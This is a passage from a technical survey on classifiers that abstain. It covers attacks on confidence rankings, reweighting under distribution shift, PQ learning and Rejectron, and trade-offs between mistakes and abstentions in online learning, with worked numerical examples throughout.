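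An attacker can raise the selective risk by changing a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. Suppose again that the classifier would get 900 of 1,000 inputs right. If an attacker moves its 100 errors to the top of the confidence ranking, a predictor with 70% coverage gives 700 answers and gets 100 of them wrong, for a selective risk of about 14%. The classifier's accuracy over all inputs is still 90%, so a routine accuracy check would not detect the attack.

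*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) demonstrates attacks of this kind, including on SelectiveNet, a type of network that learns its own selection score. Very small changes to the images, aimed at the selection score, raised one such network's error rate on the images it accepted from 0.67% to 7.72%. Changes aimed instead at the network's ordinary confidence raised it to 8.29%, so keeping the selection score secret would not have protected this network.

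An attacker can also push confidence down to force needless abstentions. This overloads the people who handle the rejected cases and can raise selective risk. The earlier predictor made 21 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 3%. If an attacker makes it abstain on 300 inputs that it would have answered correctly, it still makes 21 errors, but in only 400 answers, so its selective risk rises to 5.25%.

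Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could itself cause needless abstentions by using uncertainty as a pretext for declining people it prefers not to serve. The error rate among the remaining answers could still look excellent.

### Reweighting the calibration data

The usual response to covariate shift is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples whose inputs have become more common. Each example's weight is the density ratio w(x), the probability density of its input x in the new data divided by its density in the old data.

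The two kinds of scanner show how this works. Suppose the calibration data contain 1,000 answered scans, of which 900 come from newer machines and include 18 errors, and 100 come from older machines and include 25 errors. Newer machines go from 90% of answered scans to 40%, so their scans get a weight of 40/90. Older machines go from 10% to 60%, so theirs get a weight of 6. The weighted number of errors is

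18 × 40/90 + 25 × 6 = 8 + 150 = 158,

and the weights of all 1,000 scans still add up to 1,000. The estimated selective risk is 15.8%, exactly the rate in the new hospital, and it required no labels from that hospital.

The estimate is less reliable than one from 1,000 ordinary examples, because 25 errors on 100 scans account for most of its value. The effective sample size, a common measure of this loss of reliability, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 265 here.

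Reweighting the calibration data works only under three conditions. The relation between input and label must stay the same, because only the old labels are available. Every kind of new input must have occurred in the calibration data, because weights cannot make up for missing examples. The density ratio between new and old inputs must also be known or estimated well. Conditional shift violates the first condition, and an attacker can violate the second by constructing inputs unlike any in the calibration data.

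Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds these weights into the conformal method. Its guarantee is exact when the density ratio is known. The method can also abstain, because it treats the new input's own error as unknown and possibly infinite. If the range must contain the true value 95% of the time, no finite range is safe when the new input has more than 5% of the total weight. With 200 calibration examples of weight 1, a new input of weight 1 has 1/201 of the total, or 0.5%, and gets a finite range. A new input of weight 20 has 20/220, or 9%, so the method abstains.

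In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, this was the only one of the 12 methods that stayed close to the 95% target on the inputs it answered under severe shift, but it abstained on 85% of inputs on average. On the five datasets where the test inputs lay entirely beyond the training range, it abstained on 98%. It abstained as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, so the abstentions were mainly due to the small effective sample size. On the concrete dataset, though, its ranges contained the true value for only 67% of the inputs it answered.

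### Why unknown weights rule out a general guarantee

Frequent abstention is a problem for anyone who must answer a minimum share of inputs, called a coverage floor. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, ask when a procedure can certify both a target selective risk and a coverage floor after covariate shift. The procedure receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It must either choose a threshold that meets both requirements, with a small chance of error, or refuse to certify any. The density ratio is unknown, except that it never exceeds a bound B.

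They prove that no such procedure can always succeed, however much data it has. The proof uses a target selective risk of 50%, a coverage floor of 50% and any B of 2 or more. For every sample size, there is a situation in which some threshold would allow answers to 75% of inputs within the target risk, yet any procedure with a valid guarantee refuses at least half the time.

A simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose a program has the same confidence in every case, so it must answer all of them or none. There are a trillion possible case histories, all equally common in the old data. The program is right on 90% of them and wrong on 10%, with no visible pattern separating the two. The target selective risk is 10%. After the shift, the histories it gets wrong may have disappeared, which makes its selective risk zero, or become twice as common, which makes it 20%. The density ratio is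 at most 2 in both cases.

With 10,000 labelled old cases and 10,000 unlabelled new ones, the two samples almost certainly share no history. The old cases show which histories lead to errors, and the new cases show which histories now occur, but without any overlap we cannot tell whether the histories that now occur lead to errors. A procedure that certifies the program when it is safe will therefore certify it almost as often when it is dangerous. Enough data would solve this problem for a trillion histories, but for any amount of data, the problem returns if the number of histories is large enough. Without the coverage floor, the procedure could avoid the problem by always abstaining.

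Liu and colleagues identify two ways to restore a guarantee. One is to know the density ratio exactly. The other is to divide the inputs into cells before seeing the data and assume the ratio is constant within each cell. The two kinds of scanner would be two cells. The procedure then has to estimate only one weight per cell, which it can do from a reasonable number of examples.

The amount of data also depends on how demanding the floor is. Let β be the floor and s the distance from the floor to the highest coverage that the target allows. Let κ be the amount by which the error rate on inputs near that limit exceeds the target. Apart from constants and logarithms, certification takes about

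β/(κs)² labelled old examples and β/s² unlabelled new inputs,

in addition to the data for estimating the weights. Suppose the floor is 50%, the highest possible coverage is 55%, and inputs near the limit have an error rate of 20% against a target of 10%. The formulas give 20,000 labelled examples and 200 unlabelled ones. Halving the distance s quadruples both numbers.

The procedure with exact weights issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings, and the one with estimated cell weights did so in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate in these tests. Methods without a joint guarantee for risk and coverage abstained less and often failed. Weighted conformal prediction had statistically clear violations in 40 settings, and a method that used estimates without allowing for their uncertainty had them in 662. On a real task, where a question-answering system moved from Wikipedia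 articles to news stories, the cell-based procedure did not certify any threshold.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the right cells. Liu and colleagues simulated a shift in which the density ratio varied within cells and was higher where errors were more common. The cell-based procedure could not detect this and issued false certificates, while the version with exact weights remained valid.

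## Can a clean training set protect against arbitrary test inputs?

Unlike reweighting, abstention can protect against kinds of input that never occurred in the training data, even if an adversary chooses every one of them. This requires that the training examples are correctly labelled i.i.d. draws, that the relation between input and label stays the same, and that the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers any of them. The guarantee limits wrong answers on the test batch and abstentions on inputs like those in training. It can't limit abstentions on the test batch, because every input there might be unlike anything in the training data.

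### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this problem PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. With high probability, the selective predictor it produces must meet two requirements:

- At most a share ε of inputs from Q receive a wrong answer.
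- The predictor abstains on at most a share ε of fresh inputs from P.

The first requirement counts errors among all inputs from Q, so it does not bound selective risk.

The second requirement prevents the learner from abstaining on everything, and it also limits abstention on Q to the extent that P and Q overlap. The abstention rate on Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. If 90% of the test inputs still come from P and an attacker supplies the other 10%, the predictor abstains on at most 10% + ε. PQ learning guarantees no minimum coverage on Q, so the impossibility result of Liu and colleagues, which involved such a minimum, does not apply.

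A predictor that answers only where all rules in the version space agree would make no errors and so meet the first requirement, but it can fail the second completely. Suppose an illness occurs only when a blood reading lies in some narrow interval, and all 10,000 patients in the training data are healthy. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training readings, so the rules in the version space disagree almost everywhere. The predictor then abstains on almost every new patient, even without any distribution shift.

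### The algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, allows a few errors in return for far fewer abstentions. In the realizable case it works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h that gets every training label right.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that the predictor would still answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, abstain wherever this rule and h differ, and return to step 2.
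4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the remaining inputs.

Suppose there are 10,000 test readings, ε is 2%, and h labels everyone healthy. A rule that agrees with h on the training data can label readings as ill in only one gap, so step 2 finds the gap with the most test readings. Say one gap contains 3,000 of them, another contains 500, and no other gap contains more than 12. The predictor abstains on the first two gaps and then stops, because 12 is below the limit of 200. The true interval lies within a single gap, so at most 12 answers are wrong.

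The same reasoning limits errors for any class. The true rule fits every training label, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, the true rule would disagree with it that often, and the algorithm could not have stopped. This holds for any test inputs, including ones an adversary chooses with full knowledge of h and the training data.

Each round adds abstentions on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If ε is 2%, there are at most 49 rounds.

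The proof needs i.i.d. training data for its limit on abstentions. The predictor never abstains on a training example, because every rule it finds agrees with h there. A region that contains none of 10,000 independent draws from P probably has a low probability under P, unless it is complicated enough to fit between them. Here the abstention region consists of at most 49 gaps between neighboring training examples, and even the 49 most probable gaps together typically contain only about 3% of P's probability.

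For a class of VC dimension d, the abstention rate on a natural test batch drawn from P is at most

(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rounds, and so more abstentions. Balancing the two gives a bound of order √(d/n) on each, apart from a logarithm. For intervals, which have VC dimension 2, with n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, errors and abstentions are each at most 7.6%.

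Without distribution shift, error bounds in the realizable case shrink much faster, in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes. To see why in a simplified case, suppose there are 100 rare kinds of input, each with probability 1/10,000 under P. At most one kind has label 1, and everything else has label 0. About 37 of the kinds will not appear among 10,000 training examples. If the kind with label 1 is one of these, and the test inputs are spread evenly over all 100 kinds, answering 0 everywhere gets 1% of the test inputs wrong, while abstaining on the 37 unseen kinds means abstaining on 0.37% of inputs from P. With a million training examples, the same difficulty arises with 1,000 kinds that each have probability one in a million, so a hundred times more data reduces both the error rate and the abstention rate only tenfold.

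Noisy labels make matters worse. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee error and abstention rates both below √(η/8), however much data it has. When η is 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

### Why the learner must see the test inputs first

In the blood-test example, a learner that must choose its abstention rule before seeing the test batch has no good option. If it answers in some gap, the true interval may lie there, and an adversary can put the whole batch in that gap. If it abstains in every gap, it abstains on almost all inputs from P. Seeing the batch first would help, because one reading in a gap looks ordinary but 3,000 in the same gap are suspicious.

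Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten letters. They trained on eight lowercase letters and used two test sets, each half ordinary images of those letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. The rest of the second was, for each letter, 3,000 nearly identical copies of one image that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, the network with its own selection score, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals, but it failed on the repeated mistakes because it had learned where to abstain without seeing them. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, kept errors and needless abstentions low on both sets.

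The need for a batch is less of a problem for an online platform, which could recheck a day's images overnight, than for a doctor, who often has to act on one scan at a time. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes PQ learning as the offline counterpart of a model in which inputs arrive one by one.

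### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's approach, in which each abstention incurs a fixed loss c and each wrong answer a loss of 1. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) These losses are averaged over the test batch. An abstention rule that would reject many inputs from P therefore incurs no extra loss if those inputs are not in the batch.

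The algorithm again starts with a classifier h that fits the training data. For any set of abstentions, it can compute the loss that would result if the true rule were the least favourable one in the version space. It then chooses the abstentions that minimize this worst-case loss. The calculation needs only the training data, the test inputs and the class of rules.

Suppose an adversary has replaced 10% of a batch drawn from P. If we knew which inputs were replaced, we could abstain on exactly those, which would cost 0.1c, and answer the rest with the usual accuracy for i.i.d. data. This is one of the options that the algorithm compares, so the option it chooses has a worst-case loss at least as low. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

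c × (share of inputs replaced) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

The second term shrinks like d/n instead of √(d/n). The table compares it with Rejectron's bound, with δ = 5%.

| VC dimension | Examples | Rejectron: errors and abstentions, each | Fixed price: second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 17% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.2, 10% of inputs are replaced, and the other values come from the first row, the bound for a fixed abstention loss is 2.6%. Rejectron's guarantees imply a weaker bound of 11% on the same overall loss.

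The faster rate doesn't contradict the lower bound for PQ learning, because the two problems have different optimal solutions. In the example with 100 rare kinds, a learner with a fixed loss c per abstention can abstain on the whole test batch. Its loss bound allows about that much because P and Q barely overlap. PQ learning would also penalize the learner for abstaining on the same inputs under P, where they make up 1% of the distribution. Kalai and Kanade show that their method yields a PQ guarantee of order √(d/n), on average, if the learner mixes inputs from P into the test batch. Converting a PQ guarantee into a fixed-loss guarantee still gives the slow rate.

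For a shift from P to Q, the total variation distance between them replaces the share of altered inputs, and the guarantee is for the expected loss. The bound can be large even when the shift does little harm. If Q is spread evenly over half of P's range, the distance is 50%, but no input is more than twice as common as before, so answering every input at most doubles the error rate. A refined version of the bound uses this fact.

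### Computing where to abstain

Both algorithms need a subroutine that takes any labelled dataset and finds the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on it. In Rejectron's second step, the dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example with its correct label, and one copy of each test input still being answered, with the opposite of h's label. The best rule for this dataset agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees with it on as many of these test inputs as possible. But finding the best rule for arbitrary labels is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

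*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) relates PQ learning to reliable learning, in which a learner that may abstain must almost never err on noisy data. The two problems are equally hard computationally. For halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, researchers believe that the running time of any algorithm for these problems must grow exponentially with the square root of the number of input features.

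*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this obstacle by assuming that the training inputs follow a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, though the test inputs may still be arbitrary. Its method removes outliers by looking for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution.

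For a single feature with a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of x⁴ is 3. If an adversary sets 1% of the test inputs to x = 10, the average rises to about 103. Inputs with |x| > 5 make up 1% of the test inputs but fewer than one in a million ordinary ones, so the algorithm can abstain on them and still accept almost all inputs from P. It repeats this until no polynomial of the chosen degree has an unusually large average. A polynomial that approximates the true rule well on the training data must then also approximate it well, up to a constant factor, on the remaining test inputs.

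With p features and noise-free labels from a halfspace, the algorithm's running time is p to a power proportional to log(1/ε). With noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 when ε is 10%. The algorithm is efficient in theory for any fixed ε, but that exponent is far too large for practical use.

Noise also affects accuracy. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an error bound for another filter. The bound multiplies both the noise in the training data and the classifier's training error by a factor R greater than 1. If R is 10 and the noise and training error are each 1%, together they add 20 percentage points to the bound.

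### Refusing the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) develops a model in which the learner instead accepts or refuses the whole test batch. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. The learner must also accept with high probability when P and Q are identical.

These conditions allow the learner to refuse after the slightest shift, and early algorithms often did. They compared averages, such as the mean of x⁴, between the training and test inputs. In a batch of 10,000 inputs from a standard Gaussian, changing a single input to x = 30 raises this mean from 3 to about 84. The 2024 algorithms are tolerant, meaning they accept the batch as long as the total variation distance is at most some constant times ε. They can do this because they remove outliers before deciding.

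A PQ learner can easily be converted into one that accepts or refuses whole batches. The new learner refuses the batch if the PQ learner abstains on many test inputs, and otherwise guesses the few missing answers. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the reverse conversion can also be done efficiently, although it looks much harder because a refusal doesn't show which inputs caused it.

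Their proof first uses the learner's refusals to build a weak test of whether a single input comes from P or Q. Suppose the learner uses batches of 100 test inputs and accepts 99% of batches from P but only 59% of those from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 40 percentage points over 100 replacements, so some replacement lowers it by at least 0.4 points. If we then fix suitable values for the other 99 inputs, the learner's decision depends on the remaining one, and it accepts slightly more often when that input comes from P.

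The next step combines many weak tests to sort inputs into groups. Klivans and colleagues run the learner again within each group and continue splitting until the group falls into one of these cases:

| Group | What the predictor does |
|---|---|
| The learner accepts it | Answers with the learner's classifier for that group |
| Almost all of its inputs come from Q | Abstains |
| Almost all of its inputs come from P | Gives any answer, since few test inputs are affected |

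The predictor abstains on few inputs from P because few of them fall in the groups where it abstains. Its errors are also limited, both in the groups the learner accepts and in those that contain few inputs from Q.

Standard boosting, which combines weak tests by giving some examples more weight, would not work here because the learner might accept the reweighted data. Its classifier would then be accurate on the reweighted test inputs but not necessarily on the original ones. Splitting avoids this because each test input belongs to one group and keeps its original weight.

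The conversion is efficient in the theoretical sense. If the learner uses m examples, the number of sorting stages is proportional to m² · log(1/ε). With m = 1,000 and an ε of 1%, that is several million stages, before any constant factor. Because each group contains only part of P, the learner must also work for every training distribution, which rules out an algorithm designed for Gaussian inputs.

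The main consequence is that, without assumptions about P, learning with permission to refuse the whole batch is as hard as PQ learning, including for halfspaces, although it had seemed easier. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test batch. The learner can then estimate the boundary precisely enough to answer inputs far from it. It rescales the remaining inputs and repeats the process. This method is efficient for any P and Q.

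### Knowing when to stop acting

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequential decisions, such as those of a robot or self-driving car, where each action affects what it encounters next. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the same expert's situations in the test environment. For example, a company might have full data from its own cars in one city and only dashcam footage from another.

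The learner produces a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The rule must rarely stop the policy in the training environment. In the test environment, the policy's expected cost before it stops must be at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same period.

Running Rejectron separately at each step would achieve this, but the amount of data the proof requires grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of a million for a 1,000-step episode. The SeqRejectron algorithm evaluates whole episodes instead. It starts with a policy that matches the expert's recorded actions and compares it with validators, a small set of other policies that also match them. The first policy acts until any validator would take a different action.

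A small set of validators is enough. If we draw 51 policies at random from the same distribution, the chance that a particular one is the first to disagree with the chosen policy on a given recording is at most 1/51. So 50 validators will usually stop the chosen policy no later than another policy from that distribution would. A result from game theory extends this to every policy that matches the recorded actions, including the expert's.

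For deterministic policies, the amount of data needed grows with log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and not directly with episode length. The constants are large. With 1,000 policies, it takes about a million labelled episodes and as many unlabelled ones to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a stopping rate of at most 10% and an extra cost of at most 10% of the maximum.

The experiments used 30 labelled episodes and an approximate version of the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't cover them. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. The last column shows how much this closed the performance gap between the expert and a policy that never stopped.

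| Environment | Change in the test environment | Episodes stopped in training environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

These results are stronger evidence for stopping when plausible policies disagree than for the particular choice of validators. Randomly chosen validators performed about as well in every environment except Pendulum, where they did clearly worse, leaving 27% of the gap open instead of 0.2%. Whether the validators could disagree on unfamiliar situations mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree on the test recordings closed 51% of the gap, compared with 16% for near-copies of the original policy.

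The method closed none of the gap when the walker was shoved once at the start, because the situations that followed looked like those in training. When it does close the gap, it relies partly on an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty. Handing over at the start of every test episode would close the gap completely, and the guarantee does not limit how often the method hands over in the test environment.

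## Can a learner avoid mistakes on a fully adversarial stream by abstaining?

PQ learning relies on clean training data and on seeing the whole test batch before answering. On a fully adversarial stream, where an opponent picks every input one at a time, the learner has neither. If every abstention counts against the learner, abstaining cannot keep the total of mistakes and abstentions low, even for the blood-test thresholds. Abstaining works better for smaller classes of rules. For some of these classes, theorists know exactly how many abstentions are needed to avoid a given number of mistakes.

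### The midpoint adversary

Each blood-test rule labels a reading 1 if it is at or above some threshold between 0 and 1. The adversary starts with a reading of 0.5 and tosses a coin for its label. If the label is 1, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the next reading is 0.25. If the label is 0, the next reading is 0.75. The adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold and tossing a coin for the label.

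Some threshold always fits all the labels, so the data are realizable. But nothing the learner has seen helps it predict the next toss. If it answers, it is wrong half the time. If it abstains, it learns the label, but the next reading is again in the disagreement region. Over T rounds, the expected total of mistakes and abstentions is at least T/2. Randomness doesn't help the learner, because the adversary could toss all its coins in advance with the same result. Against a deterministic learner, the adversary can make every answer wrong by always giving the label the learner didn't predict.

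With i.i.d. readings, summing the earlier bound on the chance of abstaining over 1,000 rounds gives at most about 14 abstentions on average, and the learner makes no mistakes. The midpoint adversary forces at least 500 mistakes and abstentions combined, on average, even though the class is the same one, with VC dimension 1.

This adversary needs readings of unlimited precision. After 1,000 rounds, the interval in doubt is 2^(−1000) wide, so the readings have about 1,000 binary digits. If the meter had only 1,000 possible readings, the game would end after about ten rounds. A guaranteed margin would also end it. If the learner knows that no reading can lie within 0.01 of the true threshold, the midpoint strategy stops working within six rounds.

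Montasser (2026) notes in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* that a learner cannot learn intervals on the line from a fully adversarial stream, even with abstention. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by not penalizing the learner for abstaining on adversarial inputs, but the results below count every abstention.

### Littlestone dimension

The midpoint strategy amounts to a tree of possible readings and labels. Suppose the learner knows that the threshold is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The adversary can then ask two questions that the learner cannot answer safely:

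| Label of first reading, 0.5 | Second reading | Label of second reading | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

This is a mistake tree of depth 2. Every path ends in a rule that fits the labels along the way, so the adversary can contradict the learner twice and still be consistent with one of the rules. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest mistake tree. For these four thresholds it is 2, because a tree of depth 3 has eight paths and would need eight different rules. By the same argument, a class of N rules has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ N. The thresholds on the whole interval have mistake trees of every depth, so their dimension is infinite.

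*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) describes Nick Littlestone's result from the 1980s that the Littlestone dimension is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, if it must always answer and the labels are realizable. For each input, this learner computes the dimension of the rules that would remain under each possible label, then predicts the label that leaves the larger dimension.

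Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. If the hypotheses consistent with each label formed a class of dimension D, the adversary could join the two classes' trees under the current input to make a tree of depth D + 1, so the dimension before this round must have been at least D + 1. A class of dimension 9 therefore allows at most nine mistakes, however long the stream.

The Littlestone dimension also matters when no rule fits every label. According to Montasser, a class is learnable from an adversarial stream exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, just as it is learnable from i.i.d. data exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Zhang and Chaudhuri report that, with arbitrary labels, a learner can keep its mistakes to at most about √(D·T) more than the best rule makes, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, where D is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of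 rounds. For D = 9 and T = 10,000, that is about 300 extra mistakes.

### Answering only when certain

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces KWIK learning, in which a learner may abstain but must never answer wrongly. After each abstention the learner sees the correct answer, and the aim is to limit the number of abstentions.

Li and colleagues were motivated by agents that choose their own experiences. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest route through a network. It tries one route and forms a plausible estimate of all the costs from what it has seen. If the estimate makes the other routes look expensive, the agent may never try them and never discover its error. An agent that can tell which costs it hasn't yet learned will try the routes that reveal them. An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so its inputs are not i.i.d. Li and colleagues therefore let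 an adversary choose the inputs.

For a finite class with noise-free labels, the simplest KWIK method answers only when all rules in the version space agree. Each abstention reveals a label that eliminates at least one rule, so with a class of N rules the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

In one of their examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 20 customers, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs to abstain at most 379 times, even though more than a million groups of customers could turn up.

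Some infinite classes also require few abstentions. If the learner must predict each input's distance from an unknown point in the plane, three abstentions are enough, because three circles whose centres are not on one line meet in at most one point. Random noise increases the number needed. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the learner abstains for 185 tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

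The bound of N − 1 can be far above the Littlestone dimension. With 1,000 thresholds, the midpoint adversary can force only about ten abstentions, but another adversary can force 999. Each time, it presents a reading between the two lowest remaining thresholds and gives it label 0, which eliminates only the lowest one.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) describes a still larger gap for rules that give label 1 to exactly one input. If each input consists of 20 binary digits, a learner that is not allowed any mistakes may have to abstain 1,048,575 times before it finds that input. A learner that predicts 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals which input has label 1.

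### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner up to k mistakes. For any class of N rules, they prove that the learner then needs at most

(k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. With 1,000 rules, one permitted mistake reduces the bound from about 1,000 to 63, and two reduce it to 30.

When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts how many surviving rules favour each label for each input. If fewer than √N rules favour the less popular label, it predicts the more popular one. Otherwise it abstains. With 1,000 rules, the cut-off is about 31.6.

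- Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 31 of them.
- A mistake means that the less popular label was correct, which leaves at most 31 rules. The learner then switches to the KWIK method and abstains at most 30 more times.

If the learner is allowed two mistakes, the first cut-off is 100. It abstains at most ten times before its first mistake, and that mistake leaves fewer than 100 rules. It then uses the one-mistake method and abstains at most 20 more times.

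The problem resembles a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to try the floors one by one, but someone with two can skip floors with the first and use the second to check the ones in between. Similarly, a learner that can make an extra mistake can take bigger steps.

Counting rules takes too long when the class is very large, so Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for particular classes. In one such class, a patient is ill if they have at least one of certain symptoms, but the learner doesn't know which of n symptoms count. The learner answers "ill" if the patient has a symptom known to count, and "healthy" if all the patient's symptoms are known not to count. Otherwise, it answers "ill" if the patient has two or more symptoms whose status is unknown, and abstains if there is only one.

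Each mistake rules out at least two symptoms, and each abstention settles whether one symptom counts. With n symptoms and M mistakes, the learner therefore abstains at most n − 2M times. If there are 100 symptoms and it makes 20 mistakes, it abstains at most 60 times. A learner that always answers can make 100 mistakes, so the method has a better worst case whenever an abstention does less harm than a mistake.

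### The best possible trade-off

Zhang and Chaudhuri extend the Littlestone dimension to find the best trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any class. For a given k, the extended dimension is the largest number of rounds on which an adversary can force a mistake or an abstention from every deterministic learner that never makes more than k mistakes. Each node of the corresponding tree also specifies which label the adversary reveals if the learner abstains.

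In each round where the remaining rules disagree, the best learner compares predicting 0, predicting 1 and abstaining. A wrong prediction uses up one of its allowed mistakes and leaves only the rules that favoured the other label. Abstaining uses up none, but lets the adversary choose which rules remain. The learner picks the option that leads to the fewest future mistakes and abstentions in the worst case.

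For N thresholds, the extended dimension is the largest t for which the number of ways to choose at most k + 1 items out of t does not exceed N. With N = 1,000 and k = 1, t is 44, because there are 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 ways to choose at most two items out of 44, but 1,036 ways out of 45. Zhang and Chaudhuri also prove that no other class of N rules has a higher extended dimension, so the last column of this table gives the worst case for any 1,000 rules.

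| Mistakes allowed | Sayedi and colleagues' bound on abstentions | Best possible: mistakes and abstentions together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 |

The first few permitted mistakes account for nearly all of the reduction in abstentions. A learner allowed nine mistakes never needs to abstain, because it can follow the majority of the surviving rules, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

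For thresholds on the whole interval, the extended dimension is infinite for every finite k, so no fixed number of mistakes limits the abstentions. Even a low Littlestone dimension doesn't guarantee a gradual trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. For example, if at most five of infinitely many inputs have label 1, the Littlestone dimension is 5. A learner allowed five mistakes can always predict 0 for new inputs, but if it is allowed only four, the adversary can force any number of abstentions.

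Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose the only rule always gives label 0, but up to five labels in the stream may depart from it, and the learner may make at most four mistakes. Whenever the learner predicts 0 for a new input, the adversary gives label 1. Whenever it abstains, the adversary gives label 0, which uses up none of the five departures. After four mistakes, the learner has to abstain forever. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that randomizing does not avoid this problem.

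Allowing more mistakes makes finite classes learnable again. If the best of N rules disagrees with up to l labels and the learner may make k ≥ l mistakes, it can limit its abstentions to at most e · (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 rules, l = 5 and k = 7, the bound is 217.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Counting mistakes makes sense if each one does limited harm, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study such irreparable harm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, a learner that abstains hands the decision to a mentor, such as a backup driver, and sees what the mentor does.

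Each action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all T rounds safely. This objective is more demanding than regret. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds does well by the usual standard of regret, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

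Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The mentor need not be perfect, but a small regret doesn't make the learner safe if the mentor is unsafe. The goal is for total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to both approach zero as the horizon T grows. Total regret can fall as T grows because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful when T is large. The learner never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only by asking the mentor.

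To avoid asking the mentor every time, the learner has to apply the mentor's past decisions to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the old and new inputs are similar, an assumption they call local generalization. If the learner faces input x and copies what the mentor did for input x′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk in that round.

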